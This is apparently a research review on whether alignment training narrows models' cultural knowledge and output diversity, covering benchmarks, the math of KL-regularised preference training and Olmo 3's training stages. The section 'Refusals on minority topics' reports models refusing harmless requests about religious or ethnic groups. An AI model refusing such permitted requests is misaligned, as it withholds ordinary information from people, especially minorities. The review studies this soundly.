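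| Mainly English base model | 49.1% | 75.6% |
| After Basque instructions | 47.4% | 74.0% |
| After English and Basque instructions | 47.9% | 74.5% |
| Base model with extra Basque text | 61.7% | 76.1% |
| After English instructions | 59.2% | 74.5% |

Instruction tuning lowered the Basque scores by 1 to 3 points and the worldwide scores by 1 to 2, so the loss was not clearly larger for the minority culture. Extra Basque pretraining raised the Basque score by nearly 13 points. Pretraining data seems to matter far more here than later tuning. But the questions are multiple-choice, so they test recognition rather than recall. The results also don't cover preference training, and *Do Large Language Models Know Folktales?* (2025) reports that its effect on cultural awareness has been studied less than that of other training.

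*Whose Norms?* (2026) compares how base and tuned versions of models respond when a cultural norm conflicts with a person's own preference. Tuning made Llama much more likely to side with the preference and Qwen slightly more likely, while DeepSeek and Mistral moved towards the norm.

The large losses on "culture" in Harmon and colleagues' survey don't help, because those questions were about sport and films.

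### Less culture in the training data

Post-training could weaken cultural knowledge simply by including little of it. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a language model to identify which of 5.6 million texts from ten datasets contained cultural material. This included facts about festivals, rules of etiquette, political preferences, stereotypes, and names of foods and holidays.

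| Stage | Dataset | Texts tagged | Cultural share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | CulturaX | 860,000 | 65.0% |
| SFT | Dolci Instruct, made for Olmo 3 | 1,510,000 | 12.1% |
| Preference training | UltraFeedback | 61,900 | 17.9% |
| Training to reason | OpenThoughts | 110,000 | 0.8% |

In Sahu and colleagues' totals, preference data contain more culture than SFT data, although they describe a consistent decline and write the opposite. About 42% of the SFT prompts were mathematics, which is rarely cultural, compared with 4% of the preference prompts. Within the humanities and arts, however, the cultural share fell at each step, from 88% to 49% to 36%.

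The shift towards mathematics explains only part of the fall from pretraining to SFT. If the SFT prompts had the same mix of subjects as the pretraining texts, about 26% would have been cultural.

The researchers' sampling and tagging methods probably exaggerate the fall. They tagged whole documents from pretraining but only the prompts from post-training, and a long document has more chances to mention a holiday. They also took up to 10,000 documents from each language other than English, so nearly nine-tenths of their pretraining sample was not in English. A real pretraining mix would contain much more English, and usually more code. These choices probably don't explain the whole gap between 65% and 12%, but the true gap could be much smaller.

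The study's "cultural" category also includes material about majority cultures, such as a question about how to make friends with Americans. India was the most common location in both the pretraining and the SFT data, and the 50 most common locations in the pretraining sample included only one in Africa and one in South America. Even if cultural data shrank by the same proportion for every culture, the smallest traditions would be left with very few examples, but the study doesn't show how few.

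The researchers also tested whether labels for region, subject and type of cultural content help. They trained the base version of Tiny Aya, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, on 3.1 million examples with and without these labels. The labels appeared in the prompt and at the start of the answer, and the researchers deleted many at random so that the model would learn to work without them.

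With labels, accuracy rose from 65.4% to 73.4% on NormAd, which asks whether behaviour is acceptable in a given country, and from 41.3% to 47.3% on BBQ, a test of stereotyping. On BLEnD, which tests knowledge of everyday life in different places, accuracy fell from 30.0% to 29.0%. The labels apparently helped the model apply norms without adding to what it knew. Sahu and colleagues report no scores for the base model, so the experiment can't show that labels preserved any knowledge. They acknowledge they do not know how much cultural knowledge post-training overwrites.

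### Training on survey answers

Some developers try to solve the problem by fine-tuning models on cultural data. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, found that this made models' answers more accurate on average but much less varied. They trained for cultural fit rather than general alignment, and all six of their models had already been instruction-tuned, so the study doesn't measure the effects of the training that turns a base model into an assistant.

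They trained the models on answers to 31 World Values Survey questions from about 20 people in each of 14 countries. They then gave the models descriptions of 80 other people per country and asked for the answers those people would give. Two answers count as fully similar if they match. On a scale with |*q*| options, the similarity of answers *y*₁ and *y*₂ is

similarity = 1 − |*y*₁ − *y*₂| / (|*q*| − 1)

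so neighbouring answers on a four-point scale score 0.67. *Alignment* is the average similarity between the model's answers and those of the real people. *Diversity* is one minus the average similarity between the model's answers for people from different countries. Both appear on a scale of 0 to 100.

| | Diversity | Gives the most common human answer | Options used per question |
|---|---|---|---|
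| Gemma 2 9B | 17.5 → 5.7 | 41% → 48% | 2.5 → 1.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.2 → 5.1 | 41% → 56% | 2.7 → 1.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.3 → 10.0 | 39% → 52% | 2.4 → 1.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.9 → 5.7 | 40% → 55% | 2.6 → 1.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.6 → 10.0 | 41% → 58% | 2.1 → 1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 → 3.9 | 42% → 57% | 2.3 → 1.7 |
| People | 37.9 | 50% | 3.6 |

Alignment rose by 1.7 to 11.9 points. After training, most models gave nearly the same answer when speaking for a Nigerian as when speaking for a New Zealander.

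The test exaggerates the loss, though, because the researchers always took each model's single most likely answer. Suppose 60% of a group holds one view and 40% another. A model that had learned those proportions perfectly would give the first view every time. The test can't distinguish a model that has lost the minority view from one that correctly ranks it second. The untrained models' answers varied more under the same rule, but some of that variety may have come from stereotypes about the people described. Sampling many answers for each description would show how much of the minority view remained.

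This doesn't explain every result. When asked how much they trusted people of another nationality, 54% of people chose "trust somewhat", but nearly all the trained models chose a minority answer, "do not trust very much", every time.

The evidence of harm to a specific minority is weaker. Zhang and colleagues report that training worsened the match to the Nigerian group, which the models matched worst, across all model families. But with the full training data, the match worsened in only three of the six models, and clearly in only two. Qwen 2.5 dropped from 51.5 to 37.6, while Qwen3 and Mistral improved by about 4 points. All six got worse when the researchers removed American and Australian answers from the training data, which would be unexpected if Western answers were crowding out Nigerian ones.

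### The low-rank explanation

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the answers converge because of how neural networks learn. In their account, pretraining gives the model's internal activity a low rank, meaning that a few underlying patterns, mixed in different amounts, can reproduce all of it. Fine-tuning can then make changes only within the narrow space left over, so many cultural distinctions have to share the same neurons. Patterns common to most training examples reduce the training error fastest, so they take over the shared neurons and suppress rarer patterns. Continued training pulls the remaining variation towards an average, until the model represents a Nigerian teacher and a Bolivian farmer in almost the same way.

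To test this, they recorded the 100 most active neurons in each layer for every question and pooled them. In most cases, fewer than 10% of the original neurons were still in the pool after training. The newly active neurons usually numbered less than half the original pool, and about a quarter of it in Qwen 2.5.

These results fit the explanation, but they also fit others. Counting active neurons doesn't measure rank, since a thousand neurons that always rise and fall together have a rank of one. A model that has learned to give everybody the same answer might also need fewer neurons, so the smaller pool could be a result of uniform answers rather than their cause. Zhang and colleagues say that their analysis is not a rigorous causal test. Such a test would involve varying the rank of the training updates directly and checking whether diversity changed with it.

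### Models built for India

Developers in several countries have tuned general models on local-language text, partly to make them more familiar with local culture. Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2026), in *Fluent but Foreign*, tested six Indian models and found little sign that this works. The researchers compared four of the six with the general models they were built from, using 46 multiple-choice questions about Indian customs and 20 about American ones.

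| General model → Indian model | Indian questions | American questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B → Gajendra | 57% → 45% | 69% → 59% |
| Llama 2 7B → Airavata | 57% → 52% | 69% → 70% |
| Gemma 7B → Aryabhatta | 50% → 53% | 82% → 74% |
| Mistral 3.1 24B → Sarvam-M | 81% → 79% | 92% → 87% |

Only Aryabhatta gained any Indian knowledge, and it lost more American knowledge. The smaller differences mean very little, because one question out of 46 is worth about 2 points. The researchers report even Sarvam-M's 2-point drop as statistically significant, which seems possible only if they treated 120 repetitions of each question as independent. Gajendra's 12-point drop is harder to dismiss, as is Sarvam-M's fall from 61% to 35% on questions about Indian etiquette, where guessing would score 33%. For example, Sarvam-M answered that passing the salt with the left hand was acceptable, while its parent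 model had correctly answered that it was not.

Another problem for studying alignment fine-tuning is that the "base" models in this comparison were themselves instruction-tuned, although developers often start regional tuning from the untuned versions. Agarwal and colleagues justify this by arguing that instruction tuning adds no new facts. That may be true, but it could still remove some, and their design can't detect any such loss.

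They blame the training data. Several of the Indian models learned mostly from English instructions machine-translated into Hindi, which teach the language but little about India. *From National Curricula to Cultural Awareness* (2026) supports this explanation, showing that fine-tuning can add local knowledge if the material contains some. Training Qwen3 14B on questions and answers from the Korean school curriculum improved its scores on Korean cultural knowledge, while a collection of TikTok and Reddit posts about culture barely helped.

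A model's default output can be far from what it is able to produce, as a writing experiment with 115 Indian participants shows. When Sarvam-M suggested text for essays about a favourite food or public figure, 92% of its first suggestions were not Indian, including pizza, sushi and Oprah Winfrey. It also suggested a barbecue for Indian Independence Day. When the researchers told the model that the user was Indian, all its first suggestions were Indian, though it still described them in clichés such as "spices that tell a story".

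### Fewer claims than a web search

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured how many different factual claims models make. They gave 27 models 200 prompts on each of 155 topics, split the answers into 70 million claims and grouped those with the same meaning. If *p*ᵢ is the share of claims in group *i*, then

diversity = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

This gives the effective number of distinct claims. Four equally common claims score 4, but if one claim makes up 97% of the total and three others 1% each, the score is only about 1.2.

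Every model scored below a simple baseline, the first 40 pages of Google results for the topic, which averaged 3,110. GPT-5, the best model, averaged 2,621. Models scored considerably higher when given search results, and smaller models made more varied claims than larger ones. For topics tied to a particular country, the models' claims matched English Wikipedia more closely than the local-language version in five of eight countries. They did not match the local-language version more closely for any country. The researchers asked in English, so some bias toward English Wikipedia is to be expected.

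All 27 models that Wright and colleagues tested were instruction-tuned, so the study has no base-model comparison. Diversity rose between successive versions in every model family except Qwen. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that post-training steadily narrows what models say, although pretraining also changed over the same period. The topics all have reasonably good Wikipedia articles, and Wright and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out very niche subjects. Giving base models the same prompts, reworded as the opening of an article or essay, would show whether tuning contributes to the gap.

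### Religion in everyday advice

Tuned models rarely bring up religion unless someone asks. In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) asked 27 models 150 questions about topics such as grief, marriage and forgiveness. On average, only 8.4% of the answers mentioned religion, while the 1,125 Americans who rated the questions typically said an answer would "maybe" mention it.

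That figure overstates the problem, because the researchers started with 343 questions and kept the 150 with the largest mismatch between people and models. The scoring was also stricter than they suggest. They say any mention of a religious leader earns full credit, but one of their examples of an answer with no religion recommends talking to a "spiritual advisor". The paper also contradicts itself about whether models mention religion more or less often when the subject is grief. It does show that models usually give secular advice by default, but most people in the world are religious, so this is not really a finding about minorities.

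When a model has to choose a religion, it tends to leave out smaller ones. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), four models made most of the people they invented Christian or unaffiliated, with few or no Hindus, Jews or Muslims. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025) found that Hindus were overrepresented in stories about Indian rituals in all four states it covered. Asking for diversity made little difference in three of the states. In the fourth, Odisha, it added tribal rituals but few Muslim ones.

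Islamic law offers a better way to separate what a model knows from what it says by default. Its four main Sunni schools often give different rulings and recognise one another's as valid. *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) includes 800 questions with four options, each the correct ruling of a different school, so a model's choices show which school it favours. GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali ruling 35.6% of the time, while Gemini 3 Flash divided its choices almost evenly among the schools. When a question named a school, GPT-5.1 was right 77–84% of the time for each of the four, so it favoured Hanbali rulings even though it usually knew the other schools' rulings too.

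Hanbali is the smallest of the four schools, which suggests that tuned models don't always favour the largest tradition. But the size of these preferences is uncertain. Abdelaal and colleagues report that, after they corrected for testing 26 models, only Claude Opus 4.5 differed significantly from an even split, yet 35.6% of 800 answers would be much further from an even split than the result they report for Claude. The test also omits the Shia schools, which are the real minority within Islam.

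None of these studies tested base models. To compare everyday advice fairly, researchers could give a base model the start of an advice column, sample hundreds of replies, and count how many mention prayer, clergy or a particular faith, then repeat the count after each stage of tuning.

### Refusals on minority topics

Developers train models to refuse some requests, and if those refusals fall unevenly on minorities, post-training could plausibly cut off access to what a model knows. *Divine LLaMAs* (2024) provides some early evidence by asking models to answer as followers of different religions. The Llama 2 models refused 8.5% of requests to speak as a Protestant and 7.8% as a Hindu, but almost none as a non-religious person. Llama 3 models refused less often overall, but still refused about 7–8% of requests to speak as a Jew or a Muslim.

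More recent work shows that this varies by model. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) found uneven refusals in only one of three small models, Llama 3.1 8B, and cites other research in which the same model refused harmless prompts that mentioned particular groups. Most bias tests would miss such refusals because they score only the content of answers. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) used toxic prompts, and one model declined to list stereotypes about Mexicans but listed some about the French. That refusal was inconsistent, but it doesn't deprive anyone of knowledge about Mexico.

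The missing test would ask ordinary questions about many groups, such as how each buries its dead, and compare refusal rates after SFT and after preference training. It would also check whether the base model could answer the questions that the tuned model refused.

### Oral traditions and minor schools of thought

The smallest traditions have the least evidence. Uzor, Lemofouet and Anyanwu (2026) built the test in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* from Igbo sources and had native speakers verify it. Most models showed little knowledge of Igbo culture even in English, and asking in Igbo worsened their language more than their knowledge. The researchers also warn that multiple-choice questions can make pattern-matching look like understanding, which is a reason to be cautious about the Basque and Indian results.

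Claude and Gemini did better with Rajasthani, Tamil and Bengali oral traditions. *Which India Survives Translation?* (2026) reports that the models' stories stayed close to reference texts from the right tradition and did not merge into a generic Indian style. Prompts in the regional language produced a weaker match for all three traditions, although the software that compared the texts may be less accurate in those languages.

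*Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) compared simulated philosophers of science with real ones. Average agreement with each statement differed by only about 9 percentage points between the two groups, but the simulated philosophers disagreed less with one another. A minor school would be among the first to disappear from such a sample. The evidence on Indigenous thought is little more than anecdote. In *Ontologies in Design* (2025), GPT-4 gave Buddhism its own category but put all Indigenous accounts of what exists into a single one.

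Again, no one tested a base model. Olmo 3 would be a good place to start because its training data and intermediate versions are public. Researchers could count how often a few hundred traditions each appear in the pretraining text, then ask practitioners to write free-response questions about them. Every version of the model, from base to final release, would answer the questions in a format that suited it. The researchers would also sample several hundred replies to requests such as "describe a funeral" and count the traditions that appear. If a tradition disappeared from those replies but the model still answered questions about it well, tuning would have changed only what the model mentions by default. If its answers also got worse, and worsened most for the traditions that are rarest in the pretraining text, that would be the first direct evidence that tuning erodes niche knowledge in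 particular.

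## Why would alignment training push out what is rare?

Preference training makes answers less likely when fewer raters prefer them, not simply because they are rare. The reduction is often far larger than the votes would justify. Rare answers suffer from this if raters favour familiar text. There is fairly good evidence that raters do favour it, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Supervised fine-tuning can reduce the variety of a model's output more directly, by training it to imitate a few sources that themselves vary little. In the most detailed study of successive training stages, supervised fine-tuning accounted for the largest loss of variety.

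### The best result under a KL penalty

RLHF usually tries to raise the average reward without moving the model too far from where it started. For a given prompt, let π₀(y) be the probability of answer y before this training, π(y) its probability afterwards, and r(y) its reward. Training tries to maximise

J = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / π₀(y)]

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL penalty, which is zero if training has changed nothing and grows as π moves away from π₀. The number β sets how much the penalty counts.

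Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, find the best π by rearranging this expression. Dividing by β and moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

J/β = −Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

The terms π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) do not add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing each of them by their total, Z, gives a proper distribution, π*, and the expression becomes

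J/β = ln Z − KL(π, π*)

Here KL(π, π*) measures how far π is from π*, in the same way that the penalty measures its distance from π₀. It is never negative, and it is zero only when π and π* are the same. Since Z does not depend on π, the best possible result is

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

An answer's new probability is therefore proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β). DPO has the same optimum.

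### How a small majority becomes a near-certainty

Developers usually turn raters' choices into rewards with the Bradley–Terry model. If two answers have rewards r₁ and r₂, the model assumes that the share of raters who prefer the first, *p*, is exp(r₁) / [exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)]. The gap between the rewards, r₁ − r₂, is therefore ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)]. When 60% of raters prefer the first answer, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405.

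Suppose the model was equally likely to give either answer before training. The optimum multiplies the odds of the majority's answer by exp(0.405/β). At β = 1 the multiplier is 1.5, so the model gives the majority's answer 60% of the time, as often as raters preferred it. At β = 0.1 the multiplier is 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58, and the model gives the majority's answer 98% of the time.

| Raters who prefer the first answer | Model gives it at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.01 |
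|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) makes the same argument and reports that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At those settings, an answer preferred by one rater in five could appear once in a million replies. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which a minority's preference virtually disappears, "preference collapse". They also cite opinion surveys by Santurkar and colleagues, which found models giving over 99% probability to the dominant view.

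Amplifying the majority is sometimes right. If 40% of raters chose the worse answer because they were careless, a model that gave it 40% of the time would reproduce their mistakes. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed on 37% of cases in the preference data they used, and that much of this was probably noise. But training can't separate careless raters from those with a minority view, because both appear in the data as votes for the other answer.

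The table describes an ideal case that real training may not reach. Developers often stop early, and the reward model may exaggerate or understate the raters' preferences. If it exaggerates them, a larger β partly compensates. The direction of the effect is well established, but the 98% figure is not a forecast for a particular model.

Researchers disagree about what causes the loss of variety. Slocum and colleagues attribute it to the KL penalty, whereas *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the goal of maximising average reward and argues that the penalty counteracts it. The formula supports the second explanation, because a larger β always keeps the model closer to its old probabilities. With no penalty, the best strategy is to give the highest-scoring answer every time, even if only 51% of raters preferred it. But the penalty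 is a poor way to protect variety, because strengthening it also stops the model from learning other things that raters want. Soft Preference Learning, which Slocum and colleagues propose as an alternative, separates the two effects.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents collapse, in the sense that every answer with a nonzero probability before training keeps a nonzero probability afterward. That probability could still be one in a million, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that someone who asks once has a realistic chance of seeing a rare answer.

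### Unpopular answers and rare ones

So far both answers have started out equally likely. In the next table, the model starts out giving one answer 10% of the time and the only alternative 90% of the time. The table shows how often the model would give the rarer answer if training reached the optimum.

| Raters who prefer the rarer answer | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 14% | 86% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% |
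| 40% | 7% | 0.2% |

The top row illustrates Xiao and colleagues' main complaint. Although 60% of raters prefer the rarer answer, at β = 1 the model gives it only 14% of the time because the starting model strongly favored the more common one. Reducing β would fix this, but it would also wipe out the answer in the bottom row. Adjusting β alone can't make the model match its raters unless the starting probabilities happen to be equal.

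The middle row matters most for rare knowledge. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that if two answers have equal rewards, their ratio stays the same whatever β is. So the optimum does not remove the tail by itself, and it may even make a rare correct answer more likely. Suppose a base model solves a problem by a common correct method 30% of the time, by an unusual correct method 2% of the time, and gets it wrong otherwise. RLVR rewards both methods equally, so once training has eliminated the errors, the common method has 94% and the unusual one 6%, three times its original share.

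GX-Chen and colleagues nevertheless count this as a failure, because they want every good answer to have a high probability, and a 15-to-1 imbalance remains. They also show that a small difference in reward can overturn the starting probabilities. At β = 0.1, an answer that starts out 15 times less likely than another becomes equally likely if its reward is higher by 0.1 × ln 15, or 0.27. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that requires only 57% of raters to prefer it. If two answers start out equally likely and β is 0.001, which they describe as common, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

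Training can still lose rare answers that the optimum would keep, because reinforcement learning only reinforces answers that the model produces during training. An answer with a 2% probability will be missing from a batch of 16 samples about 72% of the time. In those batches, training reinforces the common answer but not the rare one. This happens because of chance and limited sample size, even though the reward does not favour the common answer.

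### Do raters prefer familiar text?

For the reward to work against rare answers in particular, raters would have to like them less. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that they do. Psychologists have long found that people like things they have met before and tend to believe statements that are easy to read. If raters judge a model's answers in the same way, the reward has two parts:

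r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π₀(y)

The first part is how good the answer really is. The second is a bonus for text that the base model finds likely, which serves as a measure of familiarity, and α is the size of the bonus. Putting this into the formula for the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(r_true(y)/β)

Any positive α raises the old probabilities to a power above one. If α equals β, the power is two, and a split of 90% and 10% between two equally good answers becomes about 99% and 1%. With three equally good answers at 90%, 9% and 1%, the rarest falls to about 0.01%. Unlike majority amplification, this mechanism pushes out answers because they are rare, and the rarest answers lose the most proportionally.

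*Verbalized Sampling* tests whether raters have such a bias using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, raters tended to find the more probable answer more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with probabilities from the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, and 0.65 with those from another base model, GLM 4.5. An answer's chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when the difference in familiarity between it and the other answer went from one standard deviation below average to one above.

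A second test used five base models and four preference datasets. The models gave the preferred answer a higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs, depending on the model and dataset, compared with 50% by chance. This evidence is weaker, since a base model might give the better answer a higher probability simply because good answers resemble good writing on the web. The same worry applies to HelpSteer to a lesser degree. Two equally correct answers may still differ in clarity or completeness, so part of α may reflect quality.

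The size of the effect is less certain than those estimates suggest. The formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, but the researchers fitted α to the average per token. For answers of 100 tokens, an α of 0.57 per token is only 0.0057 for the whole answer. At β = 0.1 the power would be about 1.06, which turns a 90:10 split into 91:9. At β = 0.01 it would be 1.57, giving 97:3. The effect could be much stronger for answers of a few words, but HelpSteer's ratings don't show whether the same α applies to them.

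Typicality bias could matter most for facts that raters can't check. A rater who doesn't know where an obscure composer was born may find two answers equally plausible and choose the one that sounds more familiar, which is likely to be the more famous town. No one seems to have tested this directly. The bias would also fit the finding that reward models score African American English lower than standard English, although there are other possible explanations.

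### When models do the rating

Developers increasingly use language models as raters, and these models may also favour familiar text. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) finds that models judging other models' answers gave about twice as much probability per token to answers from their own family as to other answers. Adjusting for this difference reduced their favouritism towards their own family by 61%. Familiarity may therefore explain much of the favouritism, though the study can't establish causation.

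*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) found little sign that post-training also strengthens this preference for familiar text. If it did, each generation of models could train the next to be more conventional. The study tested every public stage of two 7-billion-parameter model families, OLMo 2 and Zephyr. The model from each stage wrote short stories and chose the better of two stories by the other family. Post-training increased the judges' preference for the more predictable story by less than one percentage point, and the data make an increase of more than about five points unlikely.

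The stories themselves did become more predictable after SFT. Their surprisal per token, measured with an unrelated base model, fell by 9% for OLMo 2 and 25% for Zephyr. DPO then reversed a little of that drop in both families. When measured with each family's own final model, surprisal fell after DPO, so preference training probably moved the stories towards a style specific to each family. But most of the drop measured with the unrelated model happened before any preference data was used, so typicality bias among raters can't explain that part.

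### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured output diversity in 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They used 15 sets of prompts covering summaries, code, mathematics, instructions, stories and contested topics, and sampled 16 answers to each prompt. A separate model converted each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Diversity is then

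diversity = 1 − average cosine similarity between pairs of answers

Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction, so a diversity of zero means that all 16 answers have essentially the same meaning.

The versions belong to three lineages with the same base model. The Think models reason before answering, and their SFT data consisted of about 2.3 million examples written by the models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct models answer directly, and their 2.2 million SFT examples came from a wider range of sources, including several generations of GPT. The RL-Zero models went through reinforcement learning without SFT or DPO. The table shows the average change at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's diversity.

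| | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Instruct's developers started its SFT from the Think model after SFT, rather than from the base model. The Think model had already lost 62% of its diversity, and training on the broader Instruct data reduced that loss to Instruct's 38%. Supervised fine-tuning therefore reduced diversity with the Think data and increased it with the Instruct data.

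DPO removed little variety from Think's answers because SFT had already made them so similar. In Instruct, where more variety remained, DPO removed much more. Think's small DPO figure therefore does not show that its preference training was gentler. The loss of variety attributed to each stage depends partly on the order in which developers run the stages.

The results also differ between tasks, which the averages don't show. PRISM includes prompts on contested topics, WritingPrompts consists of story prompts, XSum tests news summarization, and TruthfulQA consists of questions that tend to get false answers.

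| | Base | Think, after SFT | Think, final | Instruct, after SFT | Instruct, after DPO | Instruct, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 0.408 | 0.100 | 0.091 | 0.141 | 0.096 | 0.090 |
| WritingPrompts | 0.540 | 0.240 | 0.199 | 0.276 | 0.225 | 0.202 |
| XSum | 0.451 | 0.090 | 0.092 | 0.282 | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.353 | 0.119 | 0.075 | 0.327 | 0.158 | 0.115 |

Karouzos and colleagues say that Think collapses at SFT and Instruct at DPO. That holds for XSum and TruthfulQA, but on PRISM and WritingPrompts the Instruct model had already suffered most of its eventual loss by the end of SFT. These two tasks are the closest to minority opinions and niche traditions, so SFT seems the most likely main cause of the loss of such content in both lineages.

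The RL-Zero models suggest that maximising reward is not enough to cause collapse. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning has no KL penalty, so in theory nothing keeps the model close to its old probabilities, yet these models kept 93% of their diversity. This may be partly because all correct answers earned equal rewards. The training also changed the models much less. They solved 50–61% of the problems in GSM8K, the school mathematics test, compared with 93% for the final Think model, and their stories were no better than the base model's. Because they learned little about writing stories, there was little pressure on them to move away from the stories the base model wrote.

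The Think models reason before answering, which might also have reduced the variety of their answers. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by making the models answer immediately, and report that no variety returned. However, their figures show an exception for summaries. On TL;DR, which asks for summaries of Reddit posts, diversity doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. Some of the extra variety may be bad writing, since summaries of news articles got much worse when the model skipped its reasoning. On PRISM, which covers contested topics, diversity rose only from 0.091 to 0.102, which suggests that the narrowing there comes from the trained weights.

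### Imitating a narrow teacher

The difference between the Think and Instruct data suggests that a student model's range of answers depends on who wrote its SFT examples. If two related models wrote them all, the data contain only the answers those two tend to give, and a student that imitates them well will have a similar range. Both teachers had already been through post-training, so the student may also inherit whatever narrowing that caused.

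Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, provide good evidence that SFT passes on the variety in its training data. They measure how often two independent answers to the same prompt match, then divide the model's rate by the rate for the people it should imitate. If people split 60:40 on a question, two of their answers match 52% of the time. If a model splits 90:10, two of its answers match 82% of the time, giving a ratio of about 1.6. The model's answers vary too little if the ratio is above 1 and too much if it is below 1.

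Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small, already tuned models on people's answers to three large surveys. Three of the models started with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and with enough data all four came close to 1, the human level. On programming problems, where the measure was how similar two solutions were, the models started between 0.74 and 1.64, and training moved them towards 1 from both directions. The researchers also prove that the gap between the two matching probabilities cannot exceed the square root of the KL divergence between people's answers and the model's, so a model that has learned its training distribution well can't be much more repetitive than that distribution.

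This seems to contradict *Aligned but Flattened*, in which training on survey answers made models' answers nearly uniform across countries. But that study recorded only each model's most likely answer, which can look uniform even if the model has learned the minority views. Skobelev and colleagues compared whole distributions of answers.

However, their measure barely reflects the rarest answers. Suppose people's answers split 59:40:1 across three views and a model's split 60:40:0. The model has lost the rarest view, but the ratio is only 1.02. SFT on varied data can preserve the overall spread of answers, but it would take a separate test to show whether it also preserves a view held by 1% of people.

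The evidence that Olmo 3's teachers caused the loss is also incomplete. The Think and Instruct data differ in format, subject matter and number of teachers, and nobody has varied the number of teachers while keeping everything else the same. The two lineages also ended up with almost the same diversity, 38% and 34% of the original. Broader SFT data changed when the loss happened but did not prevent it, because DPO removed most of the diversity that the broader data had restored.

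### Fewer mistakes or fewer good answers?

Some of the lost variety was worth losing. A base model that gets a sum wrong can do so in many ways, and training it to get the sum right will make its answers more alike. To separate this from true narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues took six tasks with checkable answers and measured diversity twice, once among all 16 answers and once among the correct ones:

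share of true narrowing = fall in diversity among correct answers / fall in diversity among all answers

If diversity falls from 0.30 to 0.10 among all answers and from 0.20 to 0.12 among correct ones, 40% of the overall drop (0.08/0.20) is lost diversity among correct answers. The other 60% comes from removing mistakes.

True narrowing made up 83% of the loss on IFEval, a test of whether a model follows instructions such as a minimum length. It made up 57–64% on the mathematics tests, 38% on MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and less than 10% on HumanEval, another programming test. These results suggest that Lake and colleagues' claim that tuning mostly removes unhelpful content is true for only some tasks.

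IFEval is the most relevant of the six to open-ended writing, because many different texts can satisfy the same instruction. But its checks test only whether an answer follows the instruction, so a rambling or false answer of the right length counts as correct, and part of the 83% could still come from the removal of bad answers. The low figure for HumanEval may be an underestimate, because it depends on a general measure of meaning, which may treat two programs as alike because they do the same job. Measures designed for code indicate that the tuned models' correct programs are also less varied in structure, though the paper's main comparison is between tuned models on HumanEval and base models on MBPP.

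Stories and contested topics have no correct answers to check against, so this method doesn't work for them. Another model chose the Think and Instruct models' stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time, so it's hard to argue that the base model's greater variety was simply better. But this doesn't show that the stories the Think and Instruct models stopped producing were bad.

### Lower diversity is not lost knowledge

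On GSM8K, diversity fell by 70% between the base model and the final Think model, from 0.172 to 0.051. The base model solved 56% of the problems in one attempt and Think solved 93%. But given 16 attempts, every model solved between 94% and 97%, so the fall in diversity can't measure how many problems the model had forgotten how to solve.

Answers can also look alike while disagreeing. "Taxes on the rich should rise" and "taxes on the rich should not rise" differ by one word, so a measure of overall similarity may rate them as similar. Karouzos and colleagues therefore used a second model to judge whether answers contradicted each other. On PRISM, the Think models' answers still contradicted each other more often than they agreed, despite a 78% fall in diversity, while the Instruct models' answers did not. The researchers can't tell whether the contradictions reflect different points of view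 or just inconsistency in the model.

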